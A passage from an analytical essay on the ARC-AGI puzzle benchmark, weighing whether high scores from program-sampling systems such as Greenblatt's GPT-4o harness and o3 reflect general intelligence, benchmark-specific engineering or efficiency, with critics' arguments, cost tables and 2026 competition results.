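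However, knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of an unpublished puzzle. A much smaller system also provides evidence that memory is not always necessary. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu entered for the 2025 paper prize, is a network with only 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). It starts with random values and trains on a single puzzle, with no other data, for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It had nothing to retrieve except what its designers built into the network's structure, so it must have found the rules of those puzzles while working on them.

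That supports Chollet's claim that computation at test time can produce a solution to a new problem. But it makes the further inference to general intelligence harder, because each trained copy of CompressARC can solve only one puzzle. CompressARC also adjusts a single network step by step and gives one answer, rather than sampling many answers and selecting one.

Sampling and selecting contribute less to recombination than Chollet's account might suggest. In Greenblatt's system, GPT-4o did the combining when it wrote each program, and running 2,048 programs on the demonstration pairs only identified the combinations that worked. Revision, as in Berman's system, is closer to what Chollet describes, because later programs can build on earlier ones. Greenblatt's result also suggests that the ability to recombine predates o3. GPT-4o belongs to the generation that Chollet describes as unable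 to adapt, yet it wrote correct programs for more than 40 of 100 unpublished puzzles when Greenblatt sampled many programs and selected among them.

### Ability that a single answer hides

This leads to a different argument, on which the model had the ability all along and ordinary testing missed it. Berman began his project by wondering whether leading models might already have the intelligence and understanding they needed for ARC-AGI and would show it if someone prodded them enough. Greenblatt turned a similar thought into an argument in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, his June 2024 account of his system. An early, larger version had solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, using about 8,000 programs and three guesses per puzzle. He said that anyone who accepted this result had to give up one of three claims:

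1. Solving half of these puzzles requires at least a little learning on each puzzle while the system is running.
2. Choosing among some 6,000 programs by testing them does not count as learning in the usual sense.
3. Current language models never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt rejects the third claim. He argues that if the selection step did not do the learning, then GPT-4o did when it read the demonstration pairs and wrote programs close to the right one. He calls this learning very weak, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples, but says GPT-4o has "something which is well described as intelligence".

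Greenblatt answers the objection that random typing would also produce the right program eventually. He says that the number of tries matters, and that 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing. A rough calculation supports him. If a correct program is 200 characters long and each character is one of the 95 on an English keyboard, random typing would produce that exact text about once in 10^395 tries. Even if 10^24 different texts would work, the chance would be about one in 10^371 per try, whereas GPT-4o wrote a correct program for many puzzles within a few thousand tries.

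The same comparison can be made in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Choosing one of k candidates supplies at most log₂ k bits, or 11 bits for 2,048 programs. If the programs were typed at random, the search would have to supply more than 1,200 bits. The model therefore supplied nearly all the information in the final program.

But random typing is too weak a baseline, because most of those 1,200 bits go into producing Python that runs, which has nothing to do with the puzzle. A fairer comparison is the brute-force programs of 2020, which together solved 49% of the private puzzles using ready-made grid operations and no language model. High coverage can therefore come from the designer's choice of operations, with no learning on the individual puzzle, in which case Greenblatt's first claim is false.

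Greenblatt names this as his main doubt about the first claim. He thinks it applies much less to his own system, because GPT-4o wrote programs in a general-purpose language rather than assembling ready-made grid operations. This seems right, although his prompts contained hand-written solutions to other ARC-AGI puzzles. He also thought it very unlikely that GPT-4o had simply seen the public puzzles in training, and the later score of 43% on unpublished puzzles supports him.

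In a 2024 forum exchange with Greenblatt, a critic who posts as JWS objected to the word "learning" because the model's weights stay fixed after training, so a new session starts with no trace of the last one. JWS wanted to keep the third claim but admitted that rejecting either of the others felt unsatisfying. Greenblatt replied that the model's activations, the temporary values it computes from the text, do change as it reads. People also hold new information in temporary brain activity for the first minute or so, and we still call that learning. This disagreement is mostly about the definition of a word. The substantive question is how much a model can work out from a few examples within a session, and the number of samples it needs gives some idea of that.

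Research on training has since provided other evidence of hidden ability. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, which makes its successful attempts at problems more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before such training and right after it. The earlier version failed when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers drew random samples from it instead, a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 samples. The training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The paper adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

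*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Training on just one problem significantly improved a model's performance in mathematics. One problem contains almost no new knowledge, so the model must already have had the ability.

Neither experiment shows that the ability can be drawn out without checking the answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) provides better evidence of this. Its procedure repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, guided by the probability the base model assigns to each version. On the kind of problem used in reinforcement learning, a single answer produced this way was nearly as good as one from a model that had received that training. On other kinds of problem, it was sometimes better. The base model's probabilities therefore contain information about which answers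 are right, and ordinary sampling leaves much of it unused.

All three papers make it more plausible that single answers understate what a model can do. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because developers train models heavily on mathematics. In Chollet's terms, an untapped ability to solve school problems would be evidence of skill rather than intelligence. Only cases such as Greenblatt's, where the model has to infer a rule during the task to find the right answer, extend the argument to intelligence.

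### What counts as the one who solved it

JWS also objected that the 50% was not a language model's result, because it came from a model plus Greenblatt's "scaffolding" (his harness) plus program search. Greenblatt thought this a strange place to draw the line, and replied with an imaginary debate about people. A sceptic says that humans are not really intelligent, since they will never do anything as impressive as sending someone to the moon. An advocate points out that they did so in 1969. The sceptic answers that this was the work of humans plus culture plus organisations plus science, not of humans alone.

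Greenblatt argued that almost everything intelligent beings achieve depends on some structure around them, so crediting only the bare model sets a standard that people would fail too. Reaching the moon took both people and an organisation, and nobody would accept this as a reason to deny that people are intelligent. In the debate, the advocate asks the sceptic to name a specific technical feat that a fairly simple organisation of smart humans could not achieve within 15 years, and the sceptic has no answer. Greenblatt invited sceptics about language models to name something that no fairly simple structure around a model would achieve. He said that they often have something in mind, but that he did not know what Chollet's example would be.

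When pressed in 2024 to say what would settle the matter, JWS offered several predictions for the "near-ish future", assuming that developers kept to the current approach. Systems consisting mainly of a language model would not consistently fool an interrogator who knew their weaknesses, act on their own plans without human direction, bring about an exponential increase in the rate of research, or become good at controlling robots in unfamiliar physical settings. JWS added that success would be even less likely if the structure around the model stayed minimal. None of these predictions mentions grid puzzles, which made up the benchmark that had started the argument.

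JWS was not fully convinced by Greenblatt's moon comparison. JWS noted that some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking is spread across people and their tools, so the sceptic's position in the story is not absurd. JWS also argued that distinguishing a language model from a system that contains it matters in practice, because developers know how to make the model larger, but the whole system is much harder to scale up.

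Another reader of Greenblatt's post raised an objection that seems to me more damaging. A human, already a general intelligence, had studied the benchmark and worked out a procedure in which GPT-4o could be useful. GPT-4o had not devised a strategy for the puzzles and carried it out itself. The moon comparison fails here because the people in a space programme also designed the programme, whereas nothing GPT-4o did resembles designing Greenblatt's search.

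Greenblatt answered that building a structure around the model, showing it some solved examples and letting it try many times does not mean that he did its thinking. We say that humans can do mechanical engineering, even though they rely on schools and design software to do it. He agreed that some credit belonged to him and some to GPT-4o, and compared his prompts to teaching a child or giving someone glasses. He also offered an analogy that works against him. Systems built around people can remove most of the interesting intelligence from a task, as when a worker on an assembly line helps make a car without knowing how to design one. It would take evidence to tell whether GPT-4o was more like the child or the assembly worker, since calling the whole setup a "system" does not settle the question.

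### Search as a general method

The last argument is historical. Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concludes that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers who build their knowledge of a problem into their systems make progress for a while, but then it levels off, and someone overtakes them with a simpler method and more computing power. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

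His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. After a machine that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many chess researchers complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Dismissing the use of 2,048 programs per puzzle because a person would need only a few guesses is much like the chess researchers' complaint.

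Greenblatt drew a similar conclusion from his own result, expecting ARC-AGI to be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale", given suitable tools and prompts. In September 2025, the economist Brad DeLong introduced a reprint of Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025). He wrote that large models had proved its lesson truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine, at least for problems that can be described as search or learning. He also asked whether the lesson has limits and where they are.

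Opponents of this argument can cite Sutton's essay, in which he warns against building human discoveries into a system. Greenblatt spent about six days doing that. He wrote step-by-step examples by hand, divided the puzzles into two types with different prompts, and worked out text versions of the grids because GPT-4o saw the pictures poorly. He estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken about 1.5 million samples per puzzle with his first prompt and about 100,000 with his best. With revision and several prompts together, he needed about 8,000.

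The better prompts therefore had about the same effect as using 15 times as much computation, and the rest of the reduction in computation came mostly from revision, which is a more general technique. The estimates are rough because they extend a straight line far beyond the samples he drew. A follower of Sutton could still welcome them, because if a 15-fold increase in computation can replace six days of clever work on prompts, falling prices will make such work unnecessary. But the same figures suggest that, with the amount of sampling people could afford in 2024, much of the score came from work done by hand for one benchmark.

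Another difficulty is that the machine that beat Kasparov used special hardware and software and could only play chess. Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the long run. It does not imply that every system that wins by search is a step toward general intelligence, and the disappointed chess researchers were right on this narrower point.

Chollet makes a related criticism in his article on o3. A system like AlphaZero learns to generate and evaluate moves on its own, by playing. Chollet thought that o3 could not learn to generate and evaluate chains of thought on its own, and that it relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had written and labelled. If so, o3's search depended on what humans had already discovered, which Sutton would regard as a temporary advantage.

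The best reply is that search can also automate the hand-building. Chollet and colleagues write that the harnesses they have seen so far are each specific to one domain, but they mention two tools, DSPy and GEPA, that can automatically improve the prompts and other text in a system against any measure of success. Where some feedback is available, they think developers could use such tools to build general-purpose harnesses, and they expect AI companies to build the general improvements into their own services. However, they also expect the best results on particular tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and task-specific checks, which fits less well with Sutton's view.

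### What a claim about generality would require

Chollet's argument would support such a claim only if the procedures a system combines came from broad experience, not from practice on thousands of similar grids. The system would also have to produce new combinations in subjects unrelated to grids. Chollet and colleagues think present systems meet this condition only in part. They find that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their training if that training covered the general subject, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

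Hidden ability would count as general if correct answers had a usable probability on tasks unlike anything in the training data, and if those answers were too long or too varied to find by luck. Greenblatt mentions a small complication even within ARC-AGI, where some puzzles contain a choice that is hard to work out but has only about two sensible options, so a system with several guesses may get it right without understanding it.

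If the whole system deserves the credit, it has to be general. The same prompts, tests and selection rule would have to work on unrelated tasks, or the system would have to design its own new ones, as people do when they set up an organisation. JWS suggested using the same model and harness across a suite of benchmarks. Greenblatt thought it was reasonable to try general-purpose harnesses on ARC-AGI, but expected them to do substantially worse than his own.

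To support the appeal to Sutton, extra computation would have to raise the score on a benchmark for which nobody has done work like Greenblatt's six days of engineering, and without an engineer adding new prompts or representations. The system would also need some way to distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

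## The case that they are benchmark-specific engineering

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, used brute-force program search, with no language model, and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) quotes its developer: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

Critics of the later scores make much the same argument about systems that sample from language models. Some attribute the scores to the method, some to the amount of human preparation, and some to the puzzles.

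### Solving puzzles from a list of operations

According to Ferré, the winning program chose from 142 elementary transformations that its developer had written by hand. Such a transformation might mirror a grid, crop it or fill an enclosed area. A simple enumeration program applies each transformation to the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. If no single transformation works, it tries every chain of two, applying the second to the result of the first, and then every chain of three.

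In the invented puzzle from the first section, a suitable chain might split the grid into connected shapes, select the shape with the most cells, and draw it in its original place on a black grid. The program finds this chain without any hint that size matters, because it tries every chain.

Each extra step multiplies the number of chains by 142. The times in the table assume that a computer can test 10,000 chains per second.

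| Operations in the chain | Number of chains | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | under a second |
| 2 | 20,164 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 407 million | 11 hours |
| 5 | 58 billion | 67 days |

Developers can shorten the search by dropping chains that lead to a grid the program has already produced. They can also keep only the operation that brings the grid closest to the target at each step, but then the search misses any rule whose first step makes the grid look less like the answer. Neither shortcut makes up for a missing operation. If no operation on the list can compare the sizes of shapes, the program will never solve the invented puzzle. Its success depends on how well the developers guessed which concepts the puzzles would use.

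In September 2024, ARC Prize wrote that brute force with "zero AI" can solve at least 50% of ARC-AGI. The figure appears to come from the 2020 competition, where all the entries combined solved 49% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 913 teams took part, and no single program came close to 49%. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that the winner solved about 21% and a combination of the two best methods solved 31%.

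The 49% figure counts every puzzle that at least one team solved, so it is a form of coverage, calculated by people who already knew the correct answers. If ten programs each solved a random fifth of the puzzles, together they would solve about 89%, though each would score only 20%. Chollet and colleagues also describe brute-force search as the dominant technique among the successful entries, not the only one. The count is a fair estimate of how many puzzles at least one search program could solve, but a poor guide to any single program's score.

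In the ARC Prize article announcing the o3 preview's results, Chollet gave a higher figure, writing that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could now score 81% on the private puzzles. That is more than the 75.7% the o3 preview scored in its smaller run, though on a different set of puzzles. The article does not explain how the ensemble would choose its answers, so the 81% may also be coverage. The best single entry of 2024, from a team called MindsAI, scored 55.5%.

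The ensemble is weaker evidence for "zero AI" than the 2020 count, because the leading teams of 2024 all adapted their systems to each puzzle during the test, for example by test-time training. Their results show how far specialised systems could get on small budgets, which supports a different criticism from the one about mindless search.

If enumeration could also solve about half of the semi-private puzzles, Greenblatt's 43% might consist entirely of those puzzles. But the o3 preview scored 87.5%, so at least 37 or so of its solutions would have to be for puzzles that enumeration could not solve.

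ARC Prize shares the critics' premise, writing in October 2024 that brute-force search demonstrates skill and not intelligence. Chollet and colleagues agree that puzzles solvable by brute force provide no evidence of progress toward AGI, and they tried to exclude such puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 17.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

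This fall alone does not show that the new puzzles separate search from intelligence. The ARChitects' system fell from 56.0% to 2.5%, and the released o3, at its medium setting, reached only 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so in May 2025 scores on the second version did not meaningfully distinguish these systems. Land's later system, built on language models, solved 72.9% of the second version's semi-private puzzles. That result is better evidence that such systems can do something enumeration cannot, although ARC puzzles in the models' training data may have contributed to it.

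### Do language models have such a list?

Greenblatt's reply is that GPT-4o wrote in a general-purpose language and had no fixed list of operations. It also needed far fewer attempts. In 2,048 attempts, an enumeration program with 142 operations could test only about a tenth of its two-operation chains. With that many samples, plus some debugging, Greenblatt's system solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles, while the 2020 winner solved 17%. Each sample took much more computation than testing a chain, but the model was clearly not trying programs blindly.

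Systems can also do without programming languages. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that he switched from Python to English for ARC-AGI-2 because many of the rules depended on context and subtle patterns, and code for them would have been long and fragile.

Chollet has an answer to this reply, in an interview quoted in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He said that program search and language models "are the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum." Program search, he said, makes deep combinations of very few basic programs, whereas a language model has memorised a vast number of them and searches only a little way.

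He may be right that both systems combine stored pieces. But a person wrote the 142 operations with these grids in mind, while GPT-4o learned most of its pieces from text and code about other subjects. "Brute force" describes the 2020 program accurately but fits Greenblatt's poorly. Greenblatt's hand-prepared material and the puzzles themselves are better targets for criticism.

### An unusually convenient kind of problem

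In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI*, published in January 2025, a few weeks after the o3 results, Pfister and Jud object to the ARC puzzles. Both worked at Lab42, the Swiss institute that had hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

Pfister and Jud argue that every rule in ARC-AGI combines operations from a small, finite set, and that every test input has exactly one correct output. A solver can therefore assemble candidate rules mechanically and check each one against the demonstrations before submitting an answer. Pfister and Jud overstate this when they say that a rule is correct exactly when it gets every demonstration right, because a wrong rule can also fit them all. But their argument requires only a check that removes most of the bad candidates, and the demonstrations provide that.

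Pfister and Jud also argue that most problems need framing before anyone can solve them. A traveller, for example, might decide to judge routes by money and time before looking for the best one. They call the framing "exploration" and the search within a frame "exploitation", and they think exploration is considerably harder. An ARC-AGI puzzle is already framed, because the solver knows it must find the simplest rule that turns the inputs into the outputs.

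Most problems also allow only one or a few attempts. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake may cause a serious accident. A robot can practise grasping a cup in simulation first, but only if its designers know enough about the physical conditions to simulate them. Pfister and Jud conclude that what they call massive trialling cannot be a basis for AGI, because it fails where the operations are unknown or where the solver cannot test its answers in advance.

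Their claim about the operations is the weakest part of this argument. In a footnote, they observe that Chollet's list of core knowledge seems incomplete, because several puzzles use logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which he does not mention. It is also unclear how far derived concepts count. If addition is allowed, perhaps multiplication is too, then division, and with division, prime numbers. A set that grows in this way is not obviously small or known in advance. The framing is also incomplete. The solver receives a grid as an array of numbers, and someone has to decide whether to treat it as shapes, lines, holes or a repeating pattern. In 2020 the developer made that choice when he wrote the operations, whereas in Greenblatt's system GPT-4o made much of it each time it wrote a program.

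Pfister and Jud also claim that o3 worked by trying out combinations of predefined operations. They base this on Chollet's guess, in ARC Prize's article, that o3 searched through chains of thought. But chains of thought have no fixed list of operations, and Chollet denied in the same article that the score was just the result of brute-force computing. If his guess was wrong, their objection to the puzzles still holds, but their conclusion about o3 loses its support.

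### A definition without human limits

The objection follows from how Pfister and Jud define intelligence. Like Chollet, they distinguish it from skill, describing it as the ability to create new skills for previously unknown conditions. One agent is more intelligent than another if it reaches more varied goals in more varied worlds, more efficiently and with less prior knowledge. A "world" can be the physical universe, a game of Go or a mathematical system. They offer no formula and leave open how to weigh efficiency against variety.

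Chollet, however, ties the measurement to tasks that matter to people and lets every solver start with core knowledge. Pfister and Jud regard core knowledge as a peculiarly human view of the world, which might be a handicap in other worlds. By the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, every algorithm has the same average performance over all possible optimisation problems, so an algorithm can excel only on some subset of them. Pfister and Jud therefore ask for success only in worlds that have some regularity to discover.

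Their proposed benchmark would put a system into perhaps ten simulated worlds it knew nothing about beforehand. In one, it would control a robot on Mars and have to build housing for astronauts. In another, it would have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and have to produce a certain chemical element. A third might be a strategy game against people, and a fourth a world it could only observe and predict. No system would enter the same world twice. Its score would depend on how fully and efficiently it reached its goals. Testers could begin with simpler worlds.

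Nobody could write a list of 142 operations for such a test. But Pfister and Jud give only an outline, and they concede that all the worlds would have something in common, because people have to imagine them and computers have to run them. A heavily trained system might exploit what the worlds share. Pfister and Jud suggest counting training time and requiring systems to be compact, but this would bring back the question of how to weigh one resource against another. People also could not provide a baseline for some of the worlds, so scores there would be hard to interpret.

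The ARC-AGI-3 games, in which players must discover the goal and every move counts, are a more modest step in the same direction. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the developers ran up to a million random moves and required that every level after the introductory one remain unbeaten. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This design answers part of the complaint about free trials and ready-made framing. The games are still alike in many ways, since they all use a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colours and at most seven kinds of action.

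### The part that people supply

Critics can accept that the whole system can solve the puzzles and still argue that people did most of the thinking. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses the term "anthropogenic debt" for the human contributions that a general intelligence would have to make itself. He lists 17 human contributions to the success of a language model, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one by the machine, the adjustment of parameters. He compares this to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across it.

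Roitblat argues that AI succeeds after people have turned ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, a distinction he takes from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. A well-structured problem has a starting state, a set of permitted moves and a definite test of success. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these, and much of the work of solving it is supplying them. For example, someone who wants to protect Venice from flooding must first decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or reduce carbon emissions.

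He illustrates the difference by asking whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a checkerboard that is missing two opposite corners, both red. A program could try one arrangement after another, but there are many to try, since even the complete board can be covered in more than 12 million ways. A person can instead notice that every domino covers one red square and one black one. The damaged board has 30 red squares and 32 black, so no arrangement can work. The same argument works for larger boards, whereas the program would have to start again.

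Roitblat wrote in February 2025 that AI models could not switch away from the approach they were designed for. More recent models at least revise their approach within a problem. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing, partway through an ARC puzzle, that its solution might not fit and that it should explore other arrangements. Revising an approach in this way goes beyond carrying out a fixed search, though it falls short of discovering the colouring argument.

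His list of contributions is also a poor way to divide credit, because "adjustment of parameters" is a single item yet covers everything GPT-4o learned about writing Python. People do not design their own brains, so a network's design should not count against it. The charge is stronger when it concerns work people do for a particular kind of problem. Greenblatt's text versions of the grids, his worked examples and his two sets of prompts were all work of this kind, and the puzzles supplied the test of success.

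Roitblat's best example of such help involves Bongard problems, in which the solver has to name a feature that six drawings share and six others lack. In 2018, Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a neural network for a simpler version, in which it only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with a group of five. The training set was a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open question into a choice between two answers. Greenblatt did not simplify his puzzles this far, since he never gave GPT-4o a short list of rules to choose from.

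### What a score can reveal

Roitblat also argues that although a system with general intelligence would pass a test, a system that passes may not have general intelligence, because it may have succeeded in some other way. With ARC-AGI, for example, he says a computer could generate all the grid patterns that fit the puzzles' constraints, and human workers could label each one with the transformations it might illustrate. A model that reported the labels would then score well, although the workers had done all the abstraction and reasoning.

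Nobody could carry out this plan in full. Ten colours allow a billion different three-by-three grids, and the puzzles go up to 30 by 30. Even if only a tiny fraction showed a sensible pattern, the workers could never finish. But a partial version is realistic. Pfister and Jud report that some teams in 2024 trained their systems on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles.

Taken literally, Roitblat's point would also discount human test scores, because a pupil with a high mark may have practised or seen the answer key. Roitblat himself cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. He defends human testing by arguing that examiners assume a person has human intelligence and ask only how much, whereas with a machine the question is whether it has any. He adds that intelligence tests predict school grades only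 moderately well, and that the correlations behind those predictions do not carry over to machines.

This is a good reason not to give a machine an IQ. But by the same reasoning, a score can be informative when examiners know enough about the test taker, and they can learn a good deal about a machine by using unpublished puzzles, varying the conditions and reading the programs it writes. Roitblat himself calls for careful experiments of this type, like those psychologists used in the 1980s to find out whether animals had learned concepts or only specific associations. He therefore goes too far when he says that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of success.

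A score is evidence for one explanation over another when it is more likely under the first. Suppose that a system able to work out new rules has a 50% chance of solving at least 40 of 100 unpublished puzzles, and that a system relying on memorised answers has a 1% chance. Such a score then multiplies the odds that a system works out rules rather than relying on memorised answers by 50. If a solver specialised for grid puzzles also has a 50% chance, the score doesn't distinguish it from a more general solver. Roitblat's warning is sound for this comparison between specialised and general solvers, which is the one in dispute.

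It also matters less for Greenblatt's system, whose method is public, than for the o3 preview.

### Three separate charges

Critics often conflate the charges that the method is brute force, that its developers tuned it to one benchmark, and that the benchmark does not measure generality. Any of these can be true without the others.

A system can use brute force without being tuned to a particular benchmark. Brown and colleagues used the same repeated sampling for mathematics and for programming. The method is crude, but it is general wherever answers can be checked. Whether it needs too many guesses to count as intelligent is a separate question about efficiency.

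A system can also be tuned to a benchmark without brute force. ARC Prize released a program that, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. It does no search and would be useless on a new game. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize, is a less extreme case. Chollet and colleagues report that this network of seven million parameters, which improves its answer in up to 16 steps, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores are remarkable for such a small network, but it was trained on such puzzles and cannot do much else.

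Chollet and colleagues partly agree that systems have been tuned to the first two versions of the benchmark. They wrote in January 2026 that reaching the accuracy needed for the grand prize had become mainly an engineering problem, while solving the puzzles efficiently still required new science. A developer could therefore reach the 85% target without any new idea about intelligence. That would weaken the case that the developer's system is progress toward general intelligence, but the same puzzles might still be informative about a system that nobody had prepared for them.

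Pfister and Jud's objection to the benchmark applies even to solvers who did nothing suspicious. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles without enumerating programs or building a harness. We are confident that they can also learn to cook or find their way around a strange city, but that confidence comes from everything else we know about people, not from their scores. Pfister and Jud argue that the same score from a machine would not give us that confidence. Answering them would require evidence that systems which do better on the puzzles also do better on unrelated new tasks. To show that a particular system was tuned to the benchmark, a critic would instead give it a different kind of problem while leaving its prompts and tests unchanged.

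## The view that efficiency decides

Chollet and Knoop, who run the benchmark, agree with part of each case. They think the best systems do adapt to puzzles they have never seen, but that a developer can also reach a high score by using so many attempts, or so much computation, that the system deserves little credit for intelligence. Judging a result therefore requires knowing what resources the system used. Chollet and Knoop have argued this since 2024, but they have changed what they count and what they expect the count to settle.

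### From 100 guesses to the efficiency gap

ARC Prize set out the argument in September 2024, after testing o1-preview. That model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved about 21% of the 400 public puzzles, but Claude took 30 minutes and o1-preview took 70 hours. Since a model like o1 scores higher when it has longer to reason, ARC Prize argued that no single score for it can be objective, and that any comparison of two such systems' intelligence must include how much computation they used.

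The article treats intelligence as the ratio at which a system converts information into action across a range of situations. A system can seem to have a better ratio than it does if it has memorised the best actions or guesses until something works. The remark about 100 guesses is part of this argument. According to ARC Prize, people picture a handful of possible solutions and check those.

This view conflates two kinds of efficiency. Chollet's 2019 definition counts information, not computation, so discarding thousands of programs would not lower a system's rating, although it would lower it a great deal under the rule about guesses.

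Three months later, ARC Prize reported results for the o3 preview with 6 and with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough", though not AGI, and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced it. He did not think o3 was economical yet, since ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve the puzzles themselves. From then on, ARC Prize required a measure of efficiency alongside every score, starting with cost.

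Calling o3's result a breakthrough is not obviously consistent with ARC Prize's September objection to a system that made 100 guesses, since o3's larger run used ten times as many samples. Chollet could point to the smaller run, which scored 75.7% with six samples. But he also guessed that o3 explored an enormous number of paths, including dead ends, which would mean plenty of guessing within each sample. The two articles are consistent if a costly search can show that a machine has some ability to adapt, while its efficiency shows how much. Chollet did not put it that way, but this reading fits what he wrote later.

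ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues added that closing the accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 was now mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science. This is bolder than the 2024 claim because it implies a prediction that engineering will keep raising scores at a high cost, while cheap solutions will have to wait for a scientific discovery.

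### What a solved puzzle costs

The table shows how costs have moved.

| System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| NVARC, competition winner (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
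| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures available when Chollet and colleagues wrote supported their view. Poetiq's refinement loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but multiplied its cost by 38, and the best entry within the competition's limits solved less than a quarter of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also found cases where extra reasoning was unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

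The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives a figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified by ARC Prize, that is about one 8,800th of the cost of the o3 preview's larger run and one fiftieth of the cost of its smaller run. In July 2026, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described GPT-5.6 as scoring above 90% on both versions of the benchmark at a negligible cost per puzzle. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that costs would probably fall dramatically within months or years.

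Cost per puzzle doesn't measure intelligence. It fell by a factor of thousands in about a year and a half, and nobody believes that machines became thousands of times more intelligent in that time. Cheaper hardware, competition between sellers, smaller models and practice on similar puzzles can all lower the cost, but none of them makes a system better at learning something new. For example, ARC Prize's cost estimates for the o3 preview changed with OpenAI's price lists while the token counts stayed the same.

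The human price of $5 is no more reliable. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Paying $5 for each would amount to $600 and $60 an hour, so for the easier puzzles at least, the payment must have covered much more than solving time. At a wage of $20 an hour, the solving time would cost 17 cents for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and $1.67 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents, costs about a tenth of the $5 human price but three times the 17-cent one.

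### The 2026 competition

The annual competition avoids most of these pricing problems by giving every entrant the same hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private puzzles within the efficiency limits of Kaggle, the platform that hosts the contest. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives those limits as 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 GPUs, fairly modest processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. An entry has to answer all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in that time, which allows an average of three minutes per puzzle with all four GPUs running. If each GPU rents for a dollar an hour, a puzzle costs at most 20 cents, the same as NVARC's figure for 2025.

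ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, the first entries to do so. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning side's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that 3,543 teams took part and that Chen's system used open-source AI without internet access. With only 120 private puzzles, chance can easily move a score by five points, but it is unlikely to have raised four teams' scores from near the previous year's 24% to above 85%.

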